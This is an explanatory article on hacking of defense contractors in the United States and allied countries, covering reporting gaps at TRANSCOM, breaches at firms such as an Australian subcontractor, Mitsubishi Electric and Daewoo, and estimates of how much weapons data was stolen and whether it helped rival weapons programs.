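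Unclear wording in the reporting clause was part of the problem. The command wanted contractors to report any intrusion into a system that held or carried military data, but one airline thought it had to report only intrusions that affected the data itself, for example through theft. The clause did not bind the company with 24 intrusions, because it was only an option in that contract and the command never exercised it.

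Even as the command interpreted it, the clause left a large gap. Some airlines promise aircraft for emergencies but carry almost no military traffic in peacetime, so few of their systems hold military data. A foreign government could be inside most of such an airline's network, and the clause would not require the airline to report it. In 2011 these airlines provided more than 57 percent of the reserve fleet's long-range passenger capacity, by the command's measure of value.

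Other parts of the government knew of many more incidents than the command did. The FBI had identified 15 incidents at the command's contractors that were linked to advanced persistent threats, and at least nine of the 15 were successful intrusions. The Air Force's investigative service knew of 11 of them, while the command knew of only one.

Under a 2011 agreement, the FBI had to tell the Defense Department when such hackers attacked a company it knew to be a defense contractor. The military agencies that received this information needed the FBI's permission to pass it on, but they did not ask for it in any of the 15 cases. The Air Force investigators said they gave priority to other threats because most reports described only spear phishing and showed no clear connection to the Air Force.

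The Defense Cyber Crime Center, which collects reports from companies in a voluntary program, knew of ten successful intrusions at six of the command's contractors. It normally removed victims' names before sharing its findings. The command could request a name but never did. It had to give a reason for any request, and without the name it could hardly tell whether the victim was one of its contractors. Companies could also be slow to report. One reported its intrusions four to almost seven months after finding them, although the program asked for reports within 72 hours.

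The Senate Armed Services Committee found no rule that should have stopped the agencies from warning the command. The agencies mainly lacked a list of the companies the command wanted to hear about. The command sent a list of 80 companies to the FBI and the Air Force investigators on January 30, 2014, when the inquiry was almost over, and did not mark which ones were critical to its operations. An earlier list would probably have helped a great deal, because the FBI identified the 16 affected contractors once the committee gave it 79 names to check.

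TRANSCOM responded to the inquiry by requiring its contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). Gillis's *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers* reported that the committee also proposed a law that would make the Defense Department designate "operationally critical contractors" and tighten their duty to report intrusions by foreign governments. Stricter reporting rules can help only with intrusions a company has detected, and in 2019 a Navy review found that many contractors were still slow to report even those.

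## What has been stolen from contractors in allied countries?

Hackers have stolen files on American aircraft and bombs from a small Australian company, documents on submarines and destroyers from a South Korean shipbuilder, and missile data from Israeli companies. It is less clear what they took from companies in Britain and Japan. South Korean investigators blame North Korea for most of the thefts there, but there is little public evidence of who was responsible in the other countries.

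### Why sharing a weapon spreads the risk

Countries that build or repair the same weapon need much of the same technical data, so foreign companies join the many that already hold copies. Suppose each company has a 2 percent chance per year of losing a given file to hackers. If 30 companies hold copies and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses the file in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. In practice, the risk varies widely between companies, and hackers can look for the weakest.

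The country that owns the secret has limited control over how foreign companies protect it. Japan's defense contracts, for example, did not include security requirements equivalent to the American ones until 2023. A small foreign supplier may also have no direct contact with either government.

Australia's national cyber security center (ACSC, 2017) reports that hackers attack contractors for information that would be harder to take from government networks. Some also use a contractor's trusted connections to reach those networks.

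### The Australian subcontractor

In July 2016, hackers broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, four levels of subcontracting below the prime contractors. The government has not named the firm. Most of the details come from an October 2017 talk by Mitchell Clarke, an incident response manager at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also handles cyber security. iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* gives the fullest account of the talk.

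The firm had one IT employee and, according to Sophos, no regular schedule for installing security updates. Sophos writes that this employee had been in the job for only nine months, but iTnews says this about the IT manager at the time of its article, who would then have started after the break-in.

The hackers got in through an IT helpdesk server that was open to the internet and had a flaw that had been known for 12 months. They uploaded a web shell called China Chopper and then a program that collects stored passwords. Every computer at the firm had an administrator account with the same name and password, so one stolen password gave access to all of them. The hackers then copied all users' scrambled passwords from the server that checks logins, and some were simple enough to crack. According to National Law Review, the hackers could also have logged in to the firm's web portal using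 "admin" or "guest" as both username and password.

Investigators relied partly on luck to work out what had left the network. One server had not restarted since the theft, so its memory still held the command the hackers had used to pack the files. They had compressed a folder of about 30 gigabytes into two files of 4 gigabytes each, disguised as pictures. This matched a tip from an outside organization that 8 gigabytes had left the firm. The 8-gigabyte total is much better supported than the hackers' own claims in the Su Bin case, but it does not include email. The hackers had read messages in the accounts of the chief engineer and two colleagues, but ASD could not tell which messages.

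The stolen data covered the F-35, the P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft, the C-130 transport, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and several Australian naval vessels. Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* reports that US arms-export rules restricted this data. Clarke said a diagram of a new ship showed the captain's chair one meter from the navigator's. The firm had passed vetting to work with such data, but he said the vetting was not particularly thorough.

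The outside organization knew about the intrusion in July but took until November to complete the legal and regulatory steps for telling ASD, and the hackers were still active in the network then. When government investigators arrived at the firm without credentials, its staff called two official hotlines to check and were told both times that the visit was a scam.

Christopher Pyne, the defense industry minister, said the tip had come from a prime contractor. He called the stolen files "commercial data, not military data", according to iTnews' *Defence contractor did not lose classified info*. The files were unclassified, but calling export-controlled information on fighters and bombs "commercial" is misleading. Still, Clarke's example of the chairs does not show serious military harm, and the government has not published an assessment that does.

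ASD believed that the attacker was an advanced persistent threat or a state group. In Information Age's *"Extensive" hack breaches Australian defence data*, Pyne said it could be a state, a non-state group or someone working for another company, and that the government might not reveal what it knew. The public evidence does not identify a country. Chinese hackers often use China Chopper, but anyone else can use it too.

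Pyne denied that the breach reflected badly on the government's standards for suppliers. The opposition Labor Party answered that the government's responsibility for cyber security extends to its contractors, Computerworld reported. The firm's failures would have cost little to fix. ACSC claims that its eight basic measures, which include prompt updates and limits on administrator accounts, would have prevented or reduced the damage in every intrusion ASD had investigated in the past several years. ACSC is judging its own advice, but the claim is plausible for this firm if one employee could have kept up with the work.

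### BAE Systems and the Israeli missile makers

In March 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that unauthorized access to facilities and computers at BAE Systems, a British company that makes parts of the F-35, might have compromised the jet's technology. Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* adds that the inspector general accused BAE of not cooperating with the US agency that oversees contractors' security.

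BAE protested, and in October the inspector general withdrew the report for lack of evidence. Think Defence's *F35 Hacked! (and other creative headlines)* (2009) argued that inspectors had little basis for suspecting a breach just because they had not seen BAE's records. The objection is fair, but a government that cannot see a foreign contractor's records also cannot confirm that its data is safe.

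In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had reached F-35 data through the networks of two or three contractors. None of the contractors had commented publicly, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*. The hackers encrypted the data as they sent it out, so officials said they could not tell exactly what was taken. Discover Magazine's *Hackers Infiltrate Pentagon's $300 Billion Fighter Jet Project* reports that the hackers could not reach the most sensitive information and that China denied involvement.

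The Sunday Times named BAE as a victim in March 2012. Its story, copied to a pilots' forum as *Chinese steal F-35 secrets from BAE* (2012), said Chinese hackers had taken vast amounts of data and raised fears about the F-35's radar. The newspaper relied partly on a guest at a private dinner, who repeated what a BAE executive had said there. Alert 5's *Chinese hackers stole F-35 data from BAE Systems* reports that a US official, also anonymous, confirmed that hackers had compromised BAE's part of the program but said they had stolen data on only some aspects of the aircraft.

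The Sunday Times wrote that investigators had discovered the attack nearly three years earlier, which would be around the time of the Wall Street Journal's report, so the two newspapers may well have been describing the same theft. Two anonymous sources make an intrusion at BAE likely, but they disagree about its size, and neither offers public evidence that the hackers were Chinese.

The evidence of what hackers took is better for three Israeli companies, Elisra, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael. CyberESI, an American security firm, got into the hackers' communications system and saw that they had copied large amounts of data between October 2011 and August 2012. Krebs on Security (2014), a news site, reports that most of it was intellectual property on drones, rockets and the Arrow III, a missile defense system developed by Israel and the United States. CyberESI thought the attackers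 were working from China, but their location does not establish who employed them.

### Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Mitsubishi Electric

In August 2011 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest weapons maker, found viruses on 45 servers and 38 other computers. The viruses had reportedly reached a shipyard that builds destroyers, a submarine factory and a plant that designs missile guidance systems. The defense ministry learned of this from the press. Its spokesman complained that the ministry, not the company, should decide whether lost information is important, according to BBC's *Japan defence firm Mitsubishi Heavy in cyber attack*.

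Japan's defense minister said that the hackers who broke into Mitsubishi Heavy had not accessed anything important. A month later, the company admitted that someone had moved information on its products and technology between servers and that some data might have been stolen (eWeek's *Mitsubishi Heavy Admits 'Possibility' Cyber-Attackers Stole Sensitive Data* (2011)). The newspaper Asahi Shimbun cited sources who said that hackers had taken plans for fighter jets and nuclear plants (SiliconANGLE's *Hackers Absconded with Mitsubishi Heavy Warplane, Nuke Plant Data* (2011)).

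*Mitsubishi Heavy 'targeted by over 50 computer viruses'* (2011) says another newspaper found that one computer had 28 types of virus, some of which existing antivirus software could have stopped. So many infections on one machine would make it hard to tell which belonged to spies. Reporters also mentioned Chinese-language script in the attack, but neither the company nor the government named a culprit, and China denied involvement.

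The break-in at Mitsubishi Electric, which makes radars and guided missiles, was more sophisticated. As at RSA's customers in 2011, a security product helped the attackers. Mitsubishi Electric (2020) published an unusually detailed timeline:

- **March 18, 2019:** The attackers exploited an unknown flaw in an antivirus management server at a site in China. They then used the server's update function to spread to other machines there.
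- **April 3:** Working through those machines, they attacked an antivirus server in Japan the same way.
- **June 28:** Security software noticed a computer behaving suspiciously, 102 days after the first entry.
- **July 17:** The company finished blocking the addresses the attackers used. It eventually suspected infections on 132 machines.
- **January 20, 2020:** It announced the breach and said that no sensitive defense information had leaked.
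- **February 7:** It found that a restricted defense document might have leaked after all, and told the defense ministry that day.

The document concerned a high-speed missile. The ministry had lent the document to the company on paper and forbidden copying, but the company made an electronic version. Keeping the document only on paper, in its locked room, would have protected it from hackers without a better firewall.

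SecurityWeek's *Japan Suspects Missile Data Leak in Mitsubishi Cyberattack* describes the weapon in the suspected leak as a prototype gliding missile for defending Japan's remote islands. CyberScoop's *Japan investigates Mitsubishi Electric breach amid national security concerns* reports that the defense ministry had sent the missile's specifications to several companies. Even for a purely national project, then, there were copies to steal at more than one company.

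In December 2021 the ministry announced that about 20,000 pieces of defense information might have leaked. Jiji Press (2021) reported that 59 of them could affect national security, including details of equipment performance and research. Mitsubishi Electric had already withdrawn its original denial, but the ministry's figure made the loss look much larger. The figure covers what the attackers could have taken and does not prove that they took it. The company said the attackers were hard to identify because they had forged their internet address. Their route through China does not show that they were Chinese.

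### North Korea's thefts from South Korea

South Korea's best-known case involves Daewoo Shipbuilding, which builds submarines and destroyers. In October 2017 the opposition lawmaker Kyung Dae-soo said that North Korean hackers had hacked the company in 2016. His office, summarizing information from the defense ministry and military agencies, reported that about 60 classified documents were among some 40,000 the hackers accessed. They included blueprints, test data and information on weapons systems, according to CNN's *North Korea accused of stealing warship blueprints in hack* (2017).

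Most of the thefts from American contractors involved unclassified data, so the loss of 60 classified documents would stand out. The public accounts do not explain how the hackers reached them. The details are also inconsistent, because Kyung said in a Reuters story carried by gCaptain that investigators had not disclosed how sensitive the documents were. The Maritime Executive's *North Korean Hackers Steal Warship Plans from DSME* reports that one of the affected ships may carry Aegis, the US Navy's combat system. If so, the theft could also have exposed American technology, though a blueprint of the ship might reveal little about how Aegis works.

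Kyung said he was "almost 100 percent certain" that North Korea was responsible. Investigators thought so because the methods closely resembled those of earlier attacks attributed to North Korea. This evidence is reasonable, but it depends on the earlier attributions being right. Daewoo's spokeswoman said she first learned of the issue on the day Kyung spoke.

Hackers broke into Daewoo again in 2020. Sources told reporters that the hackers had taken plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. South Korea's defense procurement agency confirmed the breach but rejected a newspaper's claim that North Korea was behind it, because the investigation was still under way (The Record's *North Korean hackers breach South Korean submarine builder again*). The agency also denied that the hackers had stolen military secrets (The Chosun Ilbo's *N.Korean Hackers Target S.Korean Submarine Data*). Both the sources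 and the agency could be right if the stolen submarine files were unclassified.

Later cases involved many companies at once. In December 2023 Seoul police blamed the North Korean group Andariel for stealing 1.2 terabytes of files. The victims included universities and drug companies as well as defense firms, so the total does not measure how much weapons data was taken. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean defense industry* (2023) lists information on anti-aircraft systems among the stolen material. Cybersecurity Help's *Andariel APT reportedly stole key defense technologies from South Korean defense firms* reports that some companies had not noticed the break-ins and others had kept quiet to protect their reputations.

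In April 2024 police said that North Korean groups had attacked 83 defense contractors since October 2022 and taken confidential information from about 10, KED Global (2024) reported. The Korea Times (2024) described three of the thefts:

| Group | Way in | Period | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus | An outward-facing server, then the company's internal network | From November 2022 | Key data from six internal computers |
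| Andariel | Login details from a firm that did remote maintenance for the victim | From October 2022 | Defense technology data |
| Kimsuky | The company's email servers | April to July 2023 | Technology data |

The hackers got into defense companies because some subcontractors' employees used the same password for private and work email. Rappler notes that police did not name the victims or describe the stolen data. Nobody outside the investigation can judge what the thefts were worth.

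Police based the attribution on internet addresses and malicious software. According to The Asia Business Daily, they also suspected that Kim Jong-un had given a specific order, because three groups that usually pursued different targets had attacked the defense industry at about the same time. The timing is good evidence that the groups coordinated but weak evidence of who gave the order. Lazarus later attacked the European drone makers in 2025.

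### Did the partners change their rules?

Japan's changes are the best documented, though they came slowly. In October 2011, after the break-in at Mitsubishi Heavy, the government's IT promotion agency started a scheme to collect and share information on attacks, beginning with heavy-industry companies (IPA (2011)). Japan did not yet impose American-style security requirements.

After the Mitsubishi Electric breach, Japan's Ministry of Defense published its findings in 2021 and promised stricter rules for about 250 companies. According to the ministry (2024), contracts signed since April 2023 that involve protected information require security equivalent to NIST SP 800-171, the American standard with 110 requirements. The rules apply to subcontractors at every level. On paper, this closes the gap exposed by the Australian case, where the firm was four levels down the subcontracting chain.

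Asia Times' *US goading Japan to up its cybersecurity game* (2023) attributes the change to repeated hacks of Japanese companies and to American pressure. US advisers also helped Japan write a manual for protecting classified information, aiming for practices "substantially equivalent" to those of the US (DVIDS's *DCSA advisors assist Japan with Defense Industrial Security Manual and MISWG membership*). Japan published the manual in 2023 and became the first Asian member of an international group that standardizes such procedures.

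The partners did this partly so they could share more. ATLA's *Defense Industrial Security Manual* (2023), from the Japanese defense ministry's procurement agency, says that countries' defense industries need stronger security to exchange classified information smoothly. If the rules work, more foreign companies will hold sensitive data, but each will be harder to break into. In the earlier example, halving each company's risk to 1 percent while doubling the number of copies to 60 would leave the chance of a loss at about 45 percent.

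Japan's common rules will help only if the ministry checks that small suppliers follow them, and enforcement of such rules has been weak in the United States.

Australia's early efforts relied more on persuasion. The ACSC reported in 2017 that agencies had held seven security forums for more than 150 defense businesses. Pyne said the industry had more than 4,000 businesses, so the forums had reached roughly 4 percent of them.

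## How much weapons data has been lost in total?

There seems to be no reliable public total. The two best-known official sources are a 2013 list of American weapons whose designs hackers had compromised, and leaked slides from the National Security Agency (NSA) that put the data stolen in a group of Chinese operations at 50 terabytes. The list gives no amounts, and the 50 terabytes includes personnel records and flight schedules as well as weapons data. Dollar figures range from $100 million to hundreds of billions a year, largely because they measure different things.

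### The Defense Science Board's list

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that the Pentagon and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses of system design information". The task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings.

The task force warned that adversaries could use stolen plans to reverse-engineer weapons. It thought the thieves had perhaps gained even more by learning how American forces use their equipment, such as which steps are automatic and which a person controls. Nobody can recreate that experience in a laboratory. The task force believed this knowledge could shorten the development of countermeasures "by years", which is plausible but too vague to serve as a measurement.

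A confidential version of the report named the weapons. Nakashima (2013), in *Confidential Report*, revealed this in the Washington Post that May. IDGA's *Report Lists U.S. Weapons System Designs Hit by Chinese Cyber Spies*, from a company that runs defense conferences, reproduces the list. It has 29 designs:

| Type | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, drones and engines | 12 | F-35, F/A-18 and EA-18, V-22, C-17, P-8, Black Hawk, RC-135, tanker conversions, Global Hawk, a micro air vehicle, the T700 engine, digital engine controls |
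| Air and missile defense | 5 | THAAD, Patriot PAC-3, Aegis, the Navy's Standard Missile, a system called EAPS |
| Other missiles and torpedoes | 4 | AMRAAM, Harpoon control system, Affordable Weapons System, Mk 54 torpedo |
| Ships and naval equipment | 3 | Littoral Combat Ship, a mine reconnaissance system, antenna mechanisms |
| Communications and logistics | 3 | WIN-T, Hawklink, Global Freight Management System |
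| Ground forces | 2 | Marine Corps tracked vehicles, Army brigade modernization |

The list also includes 21 technologies, such as rail guns and satellite communications, and several kinds of data. The data includes software code, three-dimensional models and the names of people who attended program reviews.

The number of entries is a poor measure of the size of the loss, because the F-35 and a freight management system each count as one entry. Electronic warfare appears twice among the technologies. Pocock (2013), in *List of Hacked U.S. Defense Systems Is Long*, thought the air and missile defense entries were perhaps the most serious.

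### What "compromised" left out

The list did not show when the thefts happened, how much the hackers got, or whether they had gone through the networks of the government, its contractors or their subcontractors, according to the full Washington Post story, which the Sun Journal carried. A US official told ABC News that Chinese hackers had got the information from private defense companies, but that the extent was unclear (Martinez, Meek and colleagues, 2013, *Major U.S. Weapons Compromised By Chinese Hackers, Report Warns*).

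An entry on the list could therefore represent a complete set of drawings or one maintenance manual. The hackers in the Su Bin case gave two totals for the C-17 files they stole, one more than seven times the other, and a theft of either size would have put the aircraft on the list.

Senior military and industry officials told the Post that the vast majority of the breaches were part of a Chinese campaign. The Defense Science Board itself did not accuse China. Other coverage was less clear about who had blamed China. AFP's *US weapons designs hacked by Chinese, report claims* (2013) says the board concluded that the spying had given China access to advanced technology, but also notes that the board stopped short of accusing Beijing.

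Pentagon spokesman George Little replied that the department had "full confidence in our weapons platforms". He said it was incorrect to suggest that intrusions had eroded America's capabilities or technological edge.

In June 2013 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told a Senate hearing that he was confident classified material on the F-35 was well protected but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information, Breaking Defense (2013) reported. IDGA's *Pentagon Admits F-35 Data Theft is a 'Major Problem'* quotes him as saying that such thefts reduce the cost and time adversaries need for their own designs, which "gives away a substantial advantage".

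Little denied any erosion of the United States' lead, but the lead could have shrunk without disappearing. Kendall's account is more convincing because he specified which data worried him and what an adversary could do with it. However, he was speaking to senators who decide the Pentagon's budget, so he also had a reason to stress the problem.

### The terabytes taken from the F-35

The best-known estimate for a single weapon is that hackers copied "several terabytes" of data in the F-35 break-ins. It comes from an April 2009 Wall Street Journal report, as relayed in AFP's *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009).

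Six current and former officials confirmed to the Journal that intruders had broken in repeatedly, according to Defense Industry Daily. The data concerned the aircraft's design and electronics, and the intruders also got into a system that diagnoses maintenance problems during flight. The most vital systems, such as flight controls and sensors, were not connected to the public internet.

The thieves encrypted the data, which hid its contents, but investigators could still have measured its volume. Several terabytes might be engineering drawings, recordings from test equipment or repeated copies of the same folders.

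Lockheed Martin said the Journal was wrong about successful attacks on the program, but the newspaper stood by its story (International Business Times' *Lockheed says F-35 classified data not breached*). The company's written statement denied only a breach of classified information (Associated Press story in the Sun Journal). A senior defense official, speaking anonymously, confirmed that hackers had breached the program nearly two years earlier without compromising classified data (Fox News' *Official*). The break-in is therefore well supported, but the number of terabytes is less certain.

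### What the NSA slides counted

In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published NSA slides leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The slides are about Byzantine Hades, the American code name for a group of Chinese hacking operations. An archive's record of NSA's *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (2015) dates them to 2011.

The text of the slides in Der Spiegel's *Analysis of Chinese Methods and Performed Actions* (2015) includes these figures:

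- More than 30,000 incidents and more than 500 significant intrusions in Defense Department systems. If the intrusions are part of the incidents, only about one incident in 60 was significant.
- More than 1,600 computers penetrated.
- Records on 33,000 Air Force officers.
- About 50 terabytes of data, which the NSA compared to five Libraries of Congress.
- More than $100 million spent on assessing the damage and rebuilding networks.

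The slides describe what the hackers learned more specifically than the Defense Science Board's list does. For the F-35, they mention the number and types of radar modules, methods for cooling the engine's gases, and maps of how the rear of the aircraft heats up. The Washington Free Beacon describes the engine data as important to stealth, since a hot engine is easier to detect.

The NSA may have had unusually good evidence for its figure of 50 terabytes. The Free Beacon reports that in October 2009 the agency got into a machine used by Chinese hackers and linked to the Chinese military's electronic spying department. Access to the hackers' own machines may reveal stolen files that a victim's logs do not identify. However, the three published slides do not explain how the NSA arrived at the figure.

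The slide's total of 50 terabytes covers all the targets it lists, including air refueling schedules, a system for planning troop movements, the officers' records and Navy passwords. Silicon Republic's *Snowden documents reveal China stole 50TB of fighter jet secrets* (2015) instead attributes all of it to the F-35. How much of the total was weapons data is unknown. Fifty terabytes is about 81 times the 614 gigabytes taken from the Navy's undersea warfare contractor in 2018.

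The "Top Secret" marking on the NSA's slides applies to the presentation, not necessarily to the stolen files, and could be there to protect what the agency knew about the hackers. The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015) nonetheless treats the slides as confirmation that hackers took top secret data on the F-35. A US official told reporters that classified information on the aircraft remained secure.

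The 50-terabyte figure could overstate how much weapons data was stolen, because it includes much that has nothing to do with weapons design. It could also be too low for all thefts, since it leaves out thefts by other hacking groups, intrusions the NSA did not know about and everything after about 2011.

The losses in the slides also can't simply be added to those reported earlier, because the slides and two earlier accounts may well describe the same theft. The Post dated the F-35 hack on the board's list to 2007. In April 2009, a defense official described a breach from nearly two years earlier, which also points to 2007, and The Diplomat gives that year for the theft in the slides.

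Counts of intrusions have the same problem. Fortune (2015) reported that an NSA map from February 2014 showed more than 600 successful Chinese attacks, but the map included attacks on ordinary companies and on infrastructure such as the power grid. An older edition of CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 public cases, some of which involved no hacking. The map and the survey count different things, so the difference between their totals does not show how many thefts stayed secret.

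### Measuring one theft in five ways

A total would need a common unit, and each obvious choice gives a different answer. The C-17 files from the Su Bin case are a good test because more is known about them than about most stolen data:

| Measure | Answer for the C-17 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 65 gigabytes, by the hackers' account | A photograph can take up more space than a critical drawing |
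| Number of files | 85,000 or 630,000, by the hackers' account | A parts list counts as much as a test report |
| Development cost | Billions of dollars for the whole aircraft, or under $2 million for the seven manuals that prosecutors valued in court | The owner still has the design |
| Cost of repair | No known public figure | A clean network does not bring back the files |
| Lost military advantage | Probably small in combat, because the C-17 is an unarmed transport | Depends on what the thief does with the files |

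Development cost is closer to an upper limit on what a thief might save than to what the owner loses. Boeing, for example, could still build and repair C-17s after the theft. Development cost is tempting to use as a measure of loss because companies keep records of it.

The NSA's $100 million covers repairs to networks and the cost of investigations, but not repairs to weapons. Winslow Wheeler, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the Post that if hackers had the basic algorithms of a missile, its designers might have to "start to design all over again". That could cost far more than a new network. The Pentagon might instead keep using the weapon unchanged, which would avoid the repair cost but leave the weakness in place.

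The military advantage gained from stolen data matters most and is the hardest to measure. Mark Stokes of the Project 2049 Institute, a research group on Asian security, told the Washington Post that knowing the design of THAAD or the PAC-3 could help China get ballistic missiles past American defenses.

Suppose an enemy fires ten missiles and the defender fires one interceptor at each, with an 80 percent chance of a hit. On average, two missiles get through. The enemy then steals a file that explains how the interceptor recognizes its target, and uses it to build better decoys. The decoys cut the chance of a hit to 60 percent, so on average four missiles get through.

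The defender could fire two interceptors at each missile. If the shots succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, and an average of 1.6 missiles get through. Protection is slightly better than before the theft, but the defender uses ten more interceptors. At $5 million each, the theft costs the defender $50 million per attack.

The true cost would probably be higher, because a decoy that fools the first interceptor is likely to fool the second too. It also depends on the enemy's decoys, the price of interceptors and whether there is ever a war, but not on the size of the stolen file, which might be a few pages long.

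### Where the dollar totals come from

The smallest widely repeated figure, $100 million, is the clearest. The NSA slide lists it as the cost of assessing damage and rebuilding networks, though The Diplomat presents it as "overall damage". The slide does not show the calculation.

In 2013, an anonymous senior military official made two much larger claims to the Post. He said the thefts were worth "billions of dollars of combat advantage" to China and had saved it 25 years of research and development. He did not say which weapons he meant or how he had reached either number. It is also unclear whether the 25 years refers to one program or to Chinese weapons research as a whole.

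General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, described cyber espionage in July 2012 as the "greatest transfer of wealth in history". *Chinese Hacking*, Mulvenon's written statement to a congressional commission, quotes the phrase when discussing the scale of the problem. But Alexander was describing cyber espionage in general, without naming China, and he gave no amount in the phrase. "Transfer" is also misleading for copied files, because the original owner keeps them.

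The Belfer Center's *Confronting China's Efforts to Steal Defense Information* gives the highest figure, putting American losses from the theft of military research at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That is hard to believe for weapons data alone. In 2009, developing the F-35 and building every planned aircraft was expected to cost about $300 billion, so the United States would have to lose the equivalent of the whole program roughly every year. The estimate makes more sense if it includes commercial trade secrets. The Navy's 2019 review cited an estimate of $400 billion a year for all economic espionage.

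CSIS is more cautious. It says that the long-term cost of Chinese espionage "cannot be precisely measured", that estimates for commercial and technological spying run into the billions, and that the damage from stolen weapons technology is "immeasurable". This is less useful to policymakers, but it fits the evidence better than a total without a method.

The Pentagon takes another approach, assessing how each theft affects the weapon involved. In its 2015 cyber strategy, it promised "comprehensive risk and damage assessments" of cyber espionage to guide decisions about requirements and purchases, according to a presentation published by NDIA (2015), a defense industry association. A program manager can use such an assessment to decide whether to change a radar frequency or redesign a part. This makes it much more useful than a count of gigabytes, but outsiders rarely see the results.

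In GovCIO Media's *CMMC is a National Security Imperative, DOD Official Says* (2025), Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official responsible for contractors' cybersecurity, argued for stricter checks on contractors because cyber espionage was still rising. If she is right, the losses have grown since the NSA made its slides, but we can't tell from a rise in spying how many more designs the spies obtained.

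## Did stolen data speed up rival weapons programs?

Stolen data probably saved China work on several weapons, but there is no reliable public estimate of how many years it saved. American officials have testified that the thefts helped. Yet China struggled for decades to build a good fighter engine, despite access to much foreign technology. Most of the debate concerns China's J-20 and J-35 stealth fighters and its Y-20 transport, which resemble American aircraft.

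A government can use stolen weapons data to copy a design, to avoid approaches that have already failed, or to defeat the weapon in battle. Copying a design requires engineers and factories able to make something similar, but avoiding failed approaches requires less. For example, if a stolen test report shows that a coating peels off at high speed, engineers can rule out that coating even if they are designing a different kind of aircraft.

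Stolen data can help a country defeat a weapon without building anything like it. For example, the data might show that a stealth fighter reflects radar waves ten times as strongly from behind as from the front. Detection range grows with the fourth root of reflection strength, so a radar that detects the fighter from the front at 30 kilometers would detect it from behind at 30 × 10^¼, or about 53 kilometers. The defender could then place its radars where they are likely to detect the fighter from behind.

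The hackers in the Su Bin case valued this kind of knowledge too. In a report on an unnamed weapons program, they wrote that the stolen material showed the American services' "complete coordinated combat thinking", according to a U.S. Department of Justice sentencing paper.

### Officials' testimony and the look-alike aircraft

*Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data*, a Military.com story, reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work acknowledged at a congressional hearing in the fall of 2015 that China had stolen information from defense contractors and that this had helped it develop systems. The Pentagon's head of acquisition had told senators much the same in 2013. Both men had access to classified assessments, which gives their statements some weight. But neither is quoted as naming a Chinese weapon that benefited or saying how much time China saved, so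 outsiders have no specific claim to check.

At the 2015 hearing, Senator Joe Manchin said China's J-20 was "pretty much mirroring" the F-22. He said the J-31, from which China later developed the J-35, was doing the same with the F-35.

A resemblance between two aircraft is weak evidence of theft. Public photographs showed the F-22's shape long before the J-20 flew, and engineers everywhere face the same physics when they design an aircraft to deflect radar waves. The designs also differ. Unlike the F-22, the J-20 has canards (small wings in front of the main ones), and the J-31 has two engines while the F-35 has one.

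An aircraft's shape also reveals little about its coatings, software and engines. Tai Ming Cheung (2011), a scholar of China's defense industry, found it hard to tell from early pictures of the J-20 whether the aircraft was a breakthrough or a small step forward. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) argues that the more interesting question is whether China has caught up, since blueprints of a few core technologies would hardly be enough to build an equally advanced aircraft.

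*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from the American research organization MITRE, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology, which covers much more than hacking. China has acquired aviation technology by all three routes in the title of Saunders and Wiseman's *Buy, Build, or Steal* (2011). It made Russian fighters under license, got help from Israel with radar and electronics, and hired engineers from Western aerospace firms. It also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Even if all this brought the J-20 forward by years, it would be hard to say how much hacking contributed.

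### Why a blueprint may not be enough

Security scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the best-known case that theft does not let a country catch up. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that copying weapons has become so much harder since the early twentieth century that the difficulty outweighs the help from globalization and hacking.

Combat aircraft have become much more complex, going from hundreds of parts in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers still have to find the ones that do.

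Software adds to the problem. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. The same two scholars, in an article for War on the Rocks, use an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example. At that rate, the F-35's code would start with about 33,000 defects. This estimate applies less to a thief who steals finished code, because he also gets the corrections, but he would still have to make the code work with his own radar, engine and controls.

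Their next premise is that a country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, industry and experience to use outside knowledge. Engineers who obtain a file still have to understand it, adapt it to their own materials and machines, and produce the part. During the Cold War, a spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had. Stealth aircraft also require precision, since three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the protection against radar.

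Ordinary industry no longer provides enough of this capacity. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering a good aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Gilli and Gilli argue that the laboratories, machine tools and skills for weapons are now so specialized that a strong car or electronics industry helps much less. Japan had worked with the United States on weapons for decades and led the world in many technologies, but the F-2 fighter it based on the American F-16C was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

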